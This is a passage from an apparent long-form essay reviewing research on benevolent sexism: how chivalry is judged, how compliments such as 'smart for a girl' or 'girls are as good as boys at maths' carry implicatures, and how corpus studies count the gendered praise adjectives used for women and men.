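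The rival explanation, known as the protection racket, is that women like chivalry because they need a protector against hostile men. Some experimental evidence supports this, in addition to the comparisons between countries. Gul and Kupfer cite a 2006 experiment in which women agreed more with benevolent sexism after reading that men hold hostile attitudes towards women. Barreto and Doyle report that greater fear of crime has the same effect.

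Gul and Kupfer tested this explanation in their last study by asking students how far the men around them would agree with the ASI's hostile items. Women who expected more agreement were no more attracted to the benevolent man. Gul and Kupfer accept that this doesn't refute the protection racket, since an item about women seeking power over men may not seem threatening. They suggest studying women in dangerous places, and asking how threatening the men there are and whether a partner could offer protection.

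An experiment could also separate the explanations by varying the level of danger and the kind of man described. If women want protection from hostile men, reading about local assaults should make them keener on a strong, protective man who is uninterested in commitment, and on protective neighbours and colleagues. If they mainly want commitment and support, a devoted man who can't fight should appeal to them almost as much as one who can, whatever the level of danger. If the appeal of a provider depends on women's lower earnings, it should be weaker where women earn as much as men.

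The evidence so far leans towards the investment explanation for attraction. In the first of the two studies of behaviour, women preferred the benevolent man by 1.95 points on a seven-point scale when they imagined him as a partner, but by 0.87 points when they imagined him only as a colleague. The protection racket explanation may better account for why women agree with statements about men's duty to protect them, which is different from being attracted to a particular man.

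### What the ideal asks of men

Chivalry also involves a stereotype of men as brave, protective and able to pay. *Ambivalent attitudes toward women and men* (Rollero and Fedi, 2012) explains that Glick and Fiske's theory covers traditional attitudes towards both sexes, and that each set has a hostile and a benevolent side. In 1999 Glick and Fiske published a second questionnaire, the Ambivalence toward Men Inventory, to measure attitudes towards men. One benevolent item is that men are more willing to put themselves in danger to protect others, and one hostile item is that men who help women are often trying to prove they are better than women. Someone who agrees with both items admires men for protecting women but also resents them for it.

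Boys seem to learn the protector's role early. Montesclaros describes research with children aged 3 to 11 in which boys of every age generally thought that heroes should be boys. Among adults, men who score high for benevolent sexism often step in to protect women, which psychologists call the white knight effect. But in one study Montesclaros summarises, benevolent sexism made men more likely to step in only if they also thought that achieving status was central to being a man. Some men may therefore step in as much for their own status as for the woman's safety.

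Women may penalize men who fail to provide. Silvestre, Sarlet and colleagues tested this in *Benevolent Ideology and Women's Economic Decision-Making* (2016) with two games that used imaginary money. In the first, 75 female students divided €30 between themselves and each of 12 men shown in photographs. In 38% of cases, they offered the man about a fifth of the money. The odds of a less equal offer were about 29% higher for each extra point a woman scored for benevolent sexism on the ASI's six-point scale. The women also gave less to men whose faces ten other people had judged beforehand to look benevolent.

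In the second game, men appeared to offer 48 other female students a share of €20. If a woman refused, neither of them got anything. The women accepted 88% of the equal offers but only 5% of the very unequal ones. With each extra point a woman scored on benevolent sexism, her odds of accepting a very unequal offer fell by more than half, which would lower a chance of about 5% to about 2%. Women with high scores were also more likely to accept equal offers, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

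Silvestre and colleagues conclude that women who believe men should provide expect generosity from them and punish them for being stingy. That is plausible, but the women played only with men, so the results can't show whether women high in benevolent sexism expect more from men in particular or bargain harder with everyone.

People can also think less of men who reject chivalry on principle. Barreto and Doyle report that men who express egalitarian beliefs are viewed negatively, particularly by people high in hostile sexism. People also took Mike's holding heavy doors for women as a sign that he supported equality. If they judge paying for dates the same way, a man who splits the bill because he regards his date as an equal may seem less committed to equality than one who insists on paying.

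## How can a compliment imply something its words do not say?

The readers who took Mike for a supporter of gender equality were guessing his opinions from his manners. People interpret compliments in much the same way, combining the words with what they know about the speaker and the occasion, and they often reach a conclusion the speaker never stated. Something a speaker conveys this way is called an implicature. A speaker can use one to rank women below men in a sentence that contains only praise, or can give that impression without meaning to.

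### What a reference leaves out

The term comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation usually cooperate. They try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as is needed. When a remark seems to fall short, hearers look for an explanation that would make it cooperative.

Grice's example is a letter of recommendation. A student has applied for a job in philosophy, and his teacher writes that his English is excellent and he came to tutorials regularly. The letter ends there. The employer can reason as follows:

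1. The teacher bothered to write, so he is trying to be useful.
2. He taught the student, so he knows how good the student is at philosophy.
3. He also knows that the employer wants to hear about philosophy.
4. So he must be hinting at something he would rather not write down, which is that the student is no good at it.

If a referee writes only that an accountant is delightful company and never forgets a birthday, the employer might conclude that she is bad at accounting. But the referee might think highly of her work and assume that people mainly want to hear about a woman's charm. Grice noted that implicatures are often indeterminate in this way, because several explanations can make sense of the same words. Under either explanation, the employer has learned nothing favorable about her accounting.

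Praise can be tested for this kind of implicature by comparing what it covers with what the reader needed to know. What the writer could have known also matters. In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The listener would naturally conclude that the speaker doesn't know which town. Similarly, a referee who knows the accountant only from a choir has no opinion of her accounting, so leaving it out doesn't imply a hidden criticism.

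### "Smart for a girl"

"Tall" and "smart" have no fixed threshold. A man of 1.75 metres is short for a basketball player and tall for a jockey. People judge these qualities relative to a group, called the comparison class, which a speaker can name with a phrase such as "for a jockey".

Whether naming a comparison class is insulting depends on what hearers know about that class. "Tall for a jockey" is faint praise, but "tall for a basketball player" means very tall. The grammar is the same, but hearers know that jockeys are short and basketball players are tall. "Smart for a physicist" is high praise for the same reason. "Smart for a girl" is a put-down only because the speaker and the hearer both know the stereotype that girls are less clever. In a society where everyone thought girls were cleverer than boys, it would be a great compliment.

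Hearers also notice that the speaker could have stopped at "smart". A cooperative speaker wouldn't narrow the claim without a reason, and the most likely one is that the girl would seem less impressive in a mixed group. Some speakers make this implication explicit. In *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, Jha and Mamidi (2017) collected compliments of this kind from Twitter. One person told a woman that others were probably surprised at how smart she was, "for a girl".

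A quick test is to replace "girl" with "boy" in "smart for a girl". Most English speakers would find "smart for a boy" odd, or hear it as a joke at boys' expense, which suggests that the original phrase relies on a belief about girls. "Tidy for a boy" sounds normal, and it relies on a belief about boys.

The test reveals a belief about a group, but not whether the belief is true. "Fast for a woman" is reasonable to say about a sprinter, since the fastest men run 100 metres nearly a second faster than the fastest women. There is no comparable gap in average intelligence to justify "smart for a girl".

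### "Girls are as good as boys at maths"

This sentence is meant to encourage girls, and it states that the sexes are equal. But in a comparison, whatever comes second serves as the standard. "Zebras are like horses" sounds more natural than "Horses are like zebras" because people prefer to compare the less familiar thing with the more familiar one. The Psychologist gives the example "Molly's cake is as good as Jessica's", which suggests that Jessica's baking is the standard.

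Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, tested whether this affects what people believe about the sexes. They recruited 640 American adults and gave most of them a summary of real research that had found no gap between girls and boys in the test scores of about seven million students. The summaries differed only in wording, and a comparison group read nothing. Everyone then had to say either which sex is naturally more skilled at maths or which has to work harder to be good at it. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 640 adults and a summary about verbal ability, where the usual stereotype favours girls.

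The table shows how many people sided with the stereotype, by crediting the favoured sex with more natural skill or less need for effort.

| Wording of the summary | Maths: favoured boys | Verbal ability: favoured girls |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 67% | 80% |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% | 70% |

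Reading that girls do as well as boys at maths did not weaken the stereotype about maths, though the rise from 67% to 71% could easily be chance. When the comparison was reversed to say that boys do as well as girls, most people favoured girls. When the summary named both sexes together, the answers about maths split almost evenly, as we would expect if people had no view and had to pick one.

The effect was large, but the beliefs behind it were weak. Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and Chestnut and Markman combined these ratings with the answers into a score from −100 (certain the answer is girls) to 100 (certain the answer is boys). The average was 16 for people who read that girls do as well as boys, and −21 for people who read that boys do as well as girls. Participants could not answer "neither", so some who thought the sexes were equal may have used the wording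 to choose. Others may have reported what they thought the writer believed.

Few people seem to notice anything wrong with a sentence like "Girls do just as well as boys at math." In a third experiment, 384 adults each rated whether one sentence was biased against the sex mentioned first, from −100 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). Sentences like the one about girls and math averaged −44, compared with −71 for sentences naming both sexes together and 55 for sentences with an explicit claim that one sex does worse.

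Children draw the same inference about activities they have never heard of. In *Gesture counteracts gender stereotypes conveyed through subtle linguistic cues*, Qian, Goldin-Meadow and Bian (2025) showed children aged 8 to 11 videos about a faraway planet, in which an actress said things like "Girls are as good as boys at yuzzing". When her hands were at rest, the children judged the sex named second (boys, in this example) to be naturally better in 61% of trials. When she held both palms at the same height, they did so in 45% of trials, not significantly different from an even split. In a follow-up, when she raised one hand higher for the sex named second, they did so in 72% of trials.

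Reversing the comparison in "Girls are as good as boys at maths" tests whether its order implies something. If "Boys are as good as girls at maths" seems to make a different point, the order was conveying part of the meaning. "Girls and boys are equally good at maths" avoids the problem.

### "Women are nurturing"

Linguists call a sentence like "women are nurturing" a generic, meaning that it makes a claim about a group without specifying how many members it covers. "All women are nurturing" is false if one woman isn't, and "most women are nurturing" is false if only 40% are, but the generic is much harder to refute. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie pointed out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though fewer than one in a hundred do. Someone who believes that women are nurturing can therefore dismiss an indifferent mother as an exception and keep believing it.

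Generics also suggest that a trait comes from the group's inner nature. In a 2012 experiment, Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek introduced four-year-olds and adults to an invented people called Zarpies. Some heard general statements, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs," and others heard the same facts about individual Zarpies. The first group was more likely to think that Zarpies share an inborn nature.

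This may happen even when the generic is meant to fight a stereotype. For *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026) recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their children, who were 3 to 5 years old. Children whose parents used more generics about gender, even ones that were neutral or went against a stereotype, held more stereotypes and were more inclined to think that the sexes differ by nature. The researchers suggest that "That girl is great at soccer!" may work better than "Girls are good at soccer too!", where the "too" also implies that somebody else is already good at soccer. But parents who believe in deep differences between the sexes may both use more generics and pass on their beliefs in other ways, so the recordings can't show that the generics caused the children's beliefs. The Zarpies experiment is better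 evidence of cause and effect, though people don't grow up with beliefs about Zarpies as they do about gender.

Wording can encourage gender stereotypes without mentioning gender. *Maladaptive but malleable*, a set of studies with 872 children aged 4 and 5, reports that language implying scientists are a special kind of person contributes to stereotypes about which sex does science.

Readers can test a generic claim, such as "women are nurturing," by replacing it with a claim about a particular person or a percentage. Anyone who knows the speaker's sister can check "my sister is nurturing." If "about 60% of women and about 50% of men are nurturing" sounds much less interesting than what the speaker had in mind, the speaker probably meant something about women's nature.

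### "A brilliant female surgeon"

People often treat one group as the default and label the others. Linguists call the labelled form marked, as in "female surgeon", and the default form unmarked, as in "surgeon". For nurses, men usually get the label.

Listeners expect an extra word to have a purpose. Grice imagined a reviewer who writes that a singer produced sounds corresponding closely to the score of a song. Readers wonder why the reviewer didn't just write "sang", and conclude that the performance was dreadful. Similarly, someone who hears "a brilliant female surgeon" may wonder why the speaker added "female". There may be a good reason, such as a patient asking to see a woman. Otherwise, the word suggests that a woman in the job is surprising, or that she is brilliant only compared with other women.

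Defaults partly reflect how common something is. If most surgeons in a hospital are men, people may mention that a surgeon is a woman because it is unusual. But expectations don't fully explain the words people choose. *Implicit Gender Bias in Linguistic Descriptions for Expected Events* (von der Malsburg, Poppels and Levy, 2020) studied how people referred to the next US president during the 2016 campaign. Participants rarely used "she", even when they expected Hillary Clinton to win.

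A label can also replace an achievement. Corey Cogdell-Unrein won a bronze medal in trap shooting at the 2016 Olympics, her third Games. Jha and Mamidi recount that the Chicago Tribune's tweet called her the "Wife of a Bears' lineman", because her husband played for the city's American football team, and gave neither her name nor her sport. The newspaper had an innocent reason to mention him, since its readers follow the Bears, but that doesn't explain why it left out her name and sport.

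A writer can test a label by deleting it and checking whether the audience loses anything it needs, then imagining the same sentence about the other sex. A Chicago newspaper might well mention that a male medallist was married to a local star, but omitting his name would be strange.

### "She is caring" or "she sat with him"

The same good deed can be described as a single event or as a part of someone's character. Psychologists arrange these descriptions on a four-step scale, from concrete to abstract:

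1. An action anyone could see: "Anna carried his bag."
2. An action that the speaker interprets: "Anna helped him."
3. A state of mind: "Anna cares about him."
4. A trait: "Anna is caring."

Schoel and Roessel (2014) describe later research that adds nouns as a fifth, even more abstract step. "Anna is an angel" would belong to this step.

Maass (1989), in *Language use in intergroup contexts*, showed that the choice between these steps can help maintain stereotypes. People tended to use abstract words for good behaviour by their own group and bad behaviour by another, and concrete words for the reverse. Later researchers found a broader pattern, called the linguistic expectancy bias, in which people describe behaviour more abstractly when they expected it. In three experiments reported in *How do we communicate stereotypes?* (2001), Wigboldus and colleagues had some participants write descriptions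 and others read them. Readers attributed expected behaviour more to the person's character, and less to the situation, than unexpected behaviour. The difference in abstraction helped to explain this.

People may call a woman who comforts a colleague "caring", but say that a man who does the same "sat with him for an hour". If the woman fixes the server, they may say she "sorted out the problem", but call the man "brilliant with computers" for the same work. All four descriptions are favourable and may be accurate, but people who hear only these will expect the woman to comfort the next person and the man to fix the next server.

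The evidence for this with gender is uneven. In *Does the Linguistic Expectancy Bias Extend to a Second Language?*, Garrido, Saraiva and Semin (2021) asked 29 Portuguese speakers to describe typically male and typically female things a friend had done. On the scale from 1 to 4, descriptions of male friends averaged 2.60 for typically male behaviour and 1.85 for typically female behaviour. Descriptions of female friends averaged 2.24 for typically female behaviour and 2.07 for typically male behaviour, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real but modest effect for female friends.

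A reader can test a compliment such as "she is caring" by replacing it with a description of what she did, then asking whether a man who did the same thing would have been called caring.

### Is the bias in the words or in the hearer?

People accused of giving a sexist compliment usually reply either that they meant no harm or that only a suspicious listener would hear an insult.

Grice's theory gives some support to the first reply. On his account, speakers implicate only what they intend the hearer to think, or are at least willing to let the hearer think. A teacher who sincerely tells her class that girls are as good as boys at maths, and would be horrified if anyone concluded that boys are better, has not implicated that conclusion. Her good intentions are a reason not to call her sexist, but her pupils may still infer that boys are better.

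Hearers differ a lot, which also supports the second reply. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults one of two versions of the maths summary and then asked which part of it had influenced them most. Among the 29% who did *not* point to the sentences about equality, 77% favoured boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, and 35% did after reading that boys do as well as girls. Among everyone else, the figures were 51% and 29%.

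The researchers also measured how well people spotted what such sentences imply. They described a journalist who privately believed that one of two fictional peoples was better at, say, running. Participants had to work out how the journalist would word a report that the two had performed equally well, or infer the belief from the wording. People who favoured the second-named sex in the maths task got 80% of these questions right, compared with 70% for the others. Those who were swayed were therefore, if anything, slightly better at understanding language. Holmes and colleagues think that many of the others also noticed the implication but rejected it because they recognised the stereotype, though the evidence for this is indirect.

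The wording matters as well as the hearer. Chestnut and Markman drew their groups from the same pool of people, and changing the order of "girls" and "boys" moved the share who favoured boys from 71% to 32%. Hearers don't need an existing prejudice, either. In another experiment, Holmes and colleagues used statements comparing children from Montana and Wyoming, after checking that Americans had no clear view about which are better at maths. When Montana came second, 65% of participants judged its children to be naturally better, compared with 43% when it came first. Participants in the experiment with children also could not have held a stereotype about yuzzing beforehand.

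### Which inferences can a speaker take back?

Grice offered a test of how far an inference depends on the words. Speakers can cancel a conversational implicature by adding something that rules it out, without contradicting themselves. If the addition does contradict what they said, they had already committed themselves to the belief it denies.

| Remark | Attempt to take it back | Result |
|---|---|---|
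| "Her English is excellent" (in a reference for a philosophy job) | "and she is the best philosopher I have taught" | Works |
| "Girls are as good as boys at maths" | "and boys have no more natural talent" | Works |
| "She is smart for a girl" | "and smarter than any boy in her year" | Works for her, but leaves the question of why the speaker mentioned girls |
| "She is a mother and therefore patient" | "but being a mother has nothing to do with it" | Contradiction |
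| "Women are nurturing" | "but I'm not saying anything about women in general" | Contradiction |

The remark about the mother is modelled on Grice's "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave". Grice thought that "therefore" commits the speaker to a link between being English and being brave, though the speaker hasn't strictly said there is one. He called this a conventional implicature because it comes from the word's meaning and hearers don't have to work it out.

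The objection about intent fails when a speaker cannot cancel the implication without contradiction. A man who says that women are nurturing has stated a belief about women, however fond of them he is. The objection has more force when the speaker could cancel the implication, and it is fair to ask what they meant before criticising them. But listeners may still draw the inference if nobody cancels it. Chestnut and Markman's readers had just seen evidence that girls and boys get equal scores, and most of those who read "girls do as well as boys" still thought that maths comes more naturally to boys. Equal scores don't rule that out, because girls might work harder.

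"You look pretty" passes all these tests when a friend says it before a party. It doesn't compare the listener with a group or make a claim about women, and "look" limits the praise to that evening, so the friend has no implied claim to take back.

The same words can convey more in another setting. Suppose a woman presents the annual accounts and asks her manager how it went, and he says, "You looked very pretty." She asked about her work, so she may conclude that he thought little of it or wasn't listening. He could cancel both inferences by adding that her figures were clear and her forecast convincing. But if he comments on the looks of every woman who presents and never on the men's, adding a sentence to one compliment won't change that pattern.

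## Which words of praise go to women, and which to men?

Most research suggests that people praise women's looks more than men's, though evidence from a huge collection of amateur fiction doesn't fit this pattern neatly. In the 1970s, linguists began with what they noticed in their own speech, then recorded the compliments people gave each other. Researchers now use software to count adjectives in millions of books.

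### What linguists noticed

In *Language and Woman's Place*, Lakoff (1973) sorted adjectives of approval into two groups. Anyone could say "great", "terrific", "cool" or "neat", but "adorable", "charming", "sweet", "lovely" and "divine" were largely women's words. By Lakoff's account, a man would sound wrong admiring a "lovely steel mill", and a woman who called an idea "divine" instead of "terrific" implied that it mattered only to her. Grammarphobia (2022), a blog about English, traces the view of "lovely" as an effeminate word to the 1930s.

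These claims are about who uses the words, which is easy to confuse with who receives them. Even if women say "lovely" more than men do, they may use it mostly for objects, such as curtains, rather than people.

Lakoff also discussed pairs of words that ought to differ only in sex, such as "bachelor", which suggests freedom, and "spinster", which suggests being unwanted. Reason's review of *Language and Woman's Place*, the book that grew out of the essay, adds that people say "John Smith's widow" but not "Mary Smith's widower". Even the polite word "lady" could be belittling. In Lakoff's own usage, "lady doctor" was an insult, and calling someone who made amazing things out of shoelaces a "lady" implied that she had a hobby, while calling her a "woman" implied that she might be a sculptor.

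Lakoff said that this came mainly from introspection about her own speech, the speech of people she knew, and some television. She offered it as a starting point for research. *Language and marginalized places* (Hall, 2004) describes how later linguists reinterpreted "women's language" as the way of speaking that people *associate* with women. Intuition is better evidence for that claim, since native speakers know their community's stereotypes even if they are wrong about how women talk.

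In *The Semantic Derogation of Woman* (1975), Muriel Schulz used dictionaries and word histories to argue that words for women tend to start out neutral or flattering and end up as sexual insults. "Hussy", for example, once meant a housewife. Schulz found roughly a thousand sexually derogatory words and phrases for women and far fewer for men. One dictionary she used had more than 500 synonyms for "prostitute" and 65 for "whoremonger". Hellog (2014), a Japanese blog on the history of English, quotes the paper at length.

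The imbalance is striking, but Schulz's general rule is weaker than it sounds. The 99 example words that hellog lists include "mother", "daughter", "aunt" and "girl", which all acquired a rude sense at some point but are respectable today. Some words for men have also become negative, such as "knave", which once meant a boy, and "villain", which once meant a farm worker. According to hellog, Schulz's explanation is that men disparage women because they fear sexual inadequacy, which would be hard to test with dictionary evidence.

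### Compliments written down on the spot

In 1981, Joan Manes and Nessa Wolfson analysed nearly 700 compliments from everyday American conversation. Two-thirds of the compliments that relied on an adjective used one of five: "nice", "good", "beautiful", "pretty" and "great". In *Pretty Is as Pretty Does* (1984), Wolfson drew on a larger collection to argue that a woman could expect remarks on her looks whatever her position, while people rarely made such remarks to a man of high rank.

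The New Zealand linguist Janet Holmes published a similar study in 1988, based on 484 compliments. Women gave 68% of them and received 74%. About half were from one woman to another, and only 9% were from one man to another. More than half of the compliments women received were about their appearance.

These figures support Wolfson on what people praise in women, but they fit less well with the idea that men use compliments to keep women subordinate. Roughly two-thirds of the compliments women received came from other women, and Holmes thought that women mostly used them to express friendship. The method also has a weakness, because collectors can only write down what they hear, and a female collector will hear more conversations between women.

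### "Pretty" and "handsome"

"Pretty" comes from an Old English word meaning crafty. In the late Middle Ages, people used it for clever or gallant men and for well-made things. Its present meaning, pleasing to look at in a light or delicate way, came later. "Handsome" first meant easy to handle, and later came to mean sizeable, generous and good-looking.

Traces of this history survive in the nouns each word describes. "Pretty" can describe a face, a dress, a tune or a village, while "handsome" can describe a building, a salary or an election victory, where it suggests size or substance. The division has exceptions, such as "a pretty penny", which means a lot of money.

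"Pretty" suggests youth and delicacy in a person, while "handsome" suggests strength or dignity. The difference is clearest when speakers swap the words: "a handsome woman" usually means one who is striking and no longer young, and "a pretty boy" is seldom a compliment. These associations are conventional rather than fixed. Jane Austen opened *Emma* in 1815 by calling her heroine, who is nearly 21, "handsome, clever, and rich".

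### Praise in millions of books

The largest count comes from Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*. They used 3.5 million digitised books, containing 11 billion words, in which software had already worked out the grammar of each sentence. This let them find about 37 million cases of an adjective describing a man or a woman. They then ranked adjectives by how much more often than usual each one appeared with male or female nouns, and used a sentiment dictionary to help sort them into positive, negative and neutral.

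The 25 positive adjectives that leaned most towards women include "pretty", "fair", "beautiful", "lovely", "attractive" and "beauteous", along with "charming", "sweet", "gentle" and "chaste". The 25 for men include "brave", "rational", "responsible", "ambitious", "loyal" and "chivalrous". None of the men's words is about looks. "Grand" is on both lists.

In a longer list of 200 adjectives for each sex and sentiment, women's adjectives were again more often about the body and the emotions. The books were not significantly more positive or negative about either sex, though men's adjectives were significantly more often neutral. Checking only whether the books praised men more than women would therefore have missed the difference in what the adjectives described.

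The lists need careful reading. The men's positive list includes "financial", which isn't a compliment, and their neutral list includes "Merovingian" and "Capetian", the names of French royal dynasties. The nouns that the researchers counted include "king", "duke" and "knight", which are common in history books. The statistical model estimates a separate effect for each pair of nouns, such as "knight" and "dame", which should reduce the influence of these nouns, but the dynasty names show that some of it remains. Some of the words for valour on the men's list may therefore describe knights rather than men in general.

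Film plot summaries show a similar pattern, though the method is cruder. In *The Cinderella Complex*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) collected the five words on either side of the main characters' names in 6,087 summaries. "Young" was common near both women's and men's names, but "beautiful" was more likely to appear near women's and "able" near men's. The result for "able" is doubtful as evidence about praise, because in a plot summary the word probably often comes from phrases like "is able to escape", which describe the plot and not the man's talents.

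### Beautiful men in amateur fiction

In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) analysed 1.8 billion words from Wattpad, a website where amateurs publish stories. They paid people online to sort common verbs and adjectives into 16 categories taken from research on stereotypes, such as "strong", "submissive" and "beautiful". The stories used "he" and "his" 1.24 times as often as the female pronouns, so they adjusted for this when comparing how often male and female characters received words from each category.

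Most results matched common stereotypes. Words in the "strong" category were about twice as common for male characters, and words in the "weak" category were 1.7 times as common for female ones. But words in the "beautiful" category were slightly more common for men, by a factor of 1.06. The word "beautiful" itself was used 3.3 times as often for women, but "attractive", "cute", "hot" and "gorgeous" were used more often for men.

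Fast and colleagues suspected that fan fiction about gay couples might be responsible, but men came out ahead in all 20 genres. Another possible explanation is that a girl narrates many of these stories. She calls the boy she likes "he" and herself "I", and the software counted only characters referred to as "he" or "she" or by a noun such as "brother". Whatever the reason, the result shows that writers can dwell on men's looks when it suits the story. It also shows the danger of testing a single word, since a study of "beautiful" alone would have suggested that these writers cared far more about women's looks.

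Male and female authors used common verbs and adjectives for male and female characters in almost the same way. Each word's lean towards male or female characters correlated at 0.98 between men's and women's stories. Readers didn't seem to reward every stereotype, since stories that described female characters as beautiful tended to get slightly lower ratings.

### A century of change

Hoyle and colleagues pooled books from all periods, so their lists can't show whether praise has changed. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, studied change using word embeddings, which give each word a position in an imaginary space so that words used in similar contexts are close together. They used separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century, made from American and other English-language books and periodicals.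 For each adjective, they measured the distance to the average position of words for men ("he", "him") and subtracted the distance to the average position of words for women. A positive result means the adjective is closer to the words for women.

In 1910, the ten adjectives most closely associated with women included "charming", "delicate" and "sweet", and all three were still on the list in 1950. By 1990 they had dropped out, and the list included "maternal", "caring" and "attractive". It also included "morbid" and "artificial", which shows why the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from single words.

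Groups of words are more reliable. Adjectives about intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", started out much closer to men and moved towards women, especially after the 1960s. Adjectives about appearance showed no significant trend. The shift in intelligence words fits the American opinion polls described earlier, in which people increasingly rated the sexes as equally intelligent. Together, the two results for adjectives suggest that writers came to associate women more with intelligence but no less with appearance.

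An embedding measures praise only indirectly, though. It records which words appear in similar contexts, and the appearance list includes "ugly" as well as "attractive". Garg and colleagues checked the distances against ratings from 1977 and 1990, in which people had judged how typical 230 adjectives were of each sex. The distances correlated significantly with both sets of ratings.

### Two centuries of praise in Parliament

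Politicians' speeches offer a more direct record of flattering beliefs about women. For *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, published in August 2026, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh searched House of Commons debates from 1803 to 2005 for speeches that mentioned women's suffrage, or women close to a word such as "vote". They found 6,531 speeches, of which 2,942 were actually about women's political rights. They then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label each speaker's position and any hostile or benevolent sexism. They gave it up to five speeches before and five after each one for context, and required an exact quotation to support each label.

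| Type of sexism | Supporters (2,167 speeches) | Opponents (570) | Mixed views (205) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 46% | 43% |
| Hostile only | 2% | 20% | 8% |
| Benevolent only | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| Both | 2% | 24% | 20% |

Opponents of women in politics often combined hostile and benevolent sexism. In 1872, Beresford Hope argued that the qualities that made women a comfort at home made them unfit for politics. When supporters were sexist, their sexism was usually only benevolent. Ian Paisley, welcoming a female Speaker in 1992, said that a woman has "a tenderness that some males do not have".

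The share of sexist speeches that contained hostile sexism fell from 60% in 1870–1899 to 27–30% after 1929, while the share that contained benevolent sexism stayed between 74% and 83% throughout. The researchers conclude that open hostility seems to have become less acceptable while benevolent framing persisted.

A change in who was speaking could explain the fall in hostile sexism more simply. Opponents made 35% of the relevant speeches in 1870–1899 but only 6% after 1950, and they were always the more hostile side. If supporters, opponents and people with mixed views had each used hostile sexism at the rates in the table throughout, the change in speakers alone would have cut the hostile share from about 57% to about 30%, almost exactly the observed fall. So MPs may not have become more polite about women. The hostile ones may have lost the argument and stopped making speeches about it.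 The benevolent figures are also shares of *sexist* speeches, so they don't show that benevolent sexism was as common in 1990 as in 1890.

The labels are uncertain too. Two researchers each spent about 40 hours labelling 300 randomly chosen speeches by hand. Their agreement was only 0.30 for hostile sexism and 0.27 for benevolent sexism, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, they disagreed over a 1941 speech in which Ernest Bevin exempted married women from compulsory military service. One saw benevolent sexism in it, and the other thought it had nothing to do with the topic.

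The model's agreement with the final labels was somewhat higher (0.54 and 0.46) after the researchers had settled their differences by discussion. About four in five of the speeches it flagged were correctly flagged, but it missed more than half of those the researchers had flagged, so the real rates are probably higher than those in the table. In the hand-labelled sample, 38% of supporters' speeches and 77% of opponents' speeches were sexist, and 33 of the supporters' 36 sexist speeches were purely benevolent. The contrast between the two sides looks reliable, though the exact percentages do not.

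Benevolent sexism, as the study defines it, must justify restricting women's roles. Paisley's praise of women's tenderness expresses a positive stereotype, but he was welcoming a woman into a powerful job, so it is hard to see what his remark restricts.

### When a difference is not a stereotype

People can apply a word mostly to one sex for reasons unrelated to bias. Hoyle and colleagues give the example of "pregnant". When the reason is less obvious, researchers have several ways to narrow down the explanations.

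The simplest way to compare praise of women and men is to allow for how often each sex is mentioned. The books in Hoyle and colleagues' collection contain about 63 million mentions of men and 30 million of women. If writers called men brave 2,000 times and women brave 1,000 times, the two rates would be about equal. Statistical tests can then show whether any remaining gap is larger than chance would produce.

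Genre matters because war stories need brave characters and romances need attractive ones. Fast and colleagues repeated their analysis within each genre, and most of their results held. Hoyle and colleagues didn't separate genres, which they list as a limitation of their study.

Roles are the most difficult problem, as in the invented example of reference letters for nurses and engineers. Garg and colleagues studied a version of this problem using job titles. They compared each job's closeness to words for women in an embedding of news articles with women's share of the job and with how feminine people on the internet considered it. Each measure predicted the embedding on its own, but only people's stereotypes did when both were in the same analysis. This suggests that the articles reflected beliefs about jobs more than the facts of employment, though nobody has run the same test on words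 of praise.

Hoyle and colleagues cite a 1974 study in which parents, within a day of the birth, used "beautiful", "pretty" and "cute" far more often for daughters than for sons. Differences in role can't explain the result, because newborns have no jobs and little personality. But the study involved only 30 couples, and parents fifty years ago may not be typical of parents now.

A text can contain a stereotype because its author is attacking it. Leavy, Meaney and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets*, looked at which qualities followed the word "female" in 16,426 volumes of nineteenth-century fiction and in The Guardian, a British newspaper. In the novels, these included "loveliness", "delicacy" and "modesty". In the newspaper in 2018, they included "hysteria" and "fragility", quite possibly in articles that criticised those ideas. A program that only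 counts words would count a stereotype the same way whether the writer believed it or criticised it.

### Beyond English

The split between "pretty" and "handsome" is partly an accident of English. Spanish speakers call a good-looking woman *guapa* and a good-looking man *guapo*, two forms of one adjective. They can still praise women's looks more often than men's, but they can't use this word to suggest that women and men are attractive in different ways.

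Schulz's pattern also appears in other languages. German *Dirne* once meant a girl and now means a prostitute. In Spanish, calling a man a *zorro* (fox) means he is cunning, while calling a woman a *zorra* is a sexual insult. Like Schulz's own examples, these don't show how common the pattern is.

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) is the broadest count across languages, though it covers words in general rather than praise alone. The researchers took about 100,000 English words and phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and measured how closely 12 language models associated each with women or men. The tenth of terms closest to women had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the tenth closest to men. The researchers found the same pattern in Mandarin, Persian, Dutch and Estonian.

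This fits the English findings on praise, since "pretty" is easier to picture than "rational". But the link is weak. The average correlation in English was 0.17, so gender accounts for about 3% of the variation in concreteness, and most of the terms are unrelated to praise. To learn whether Persian or Estonian speakers also praise women for their looks and men for their courage, researchers would have to count the adjectives that describe people in those languages, as Hoyle and colleagues did in English.

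## What do such compliments do to the people who receive them?

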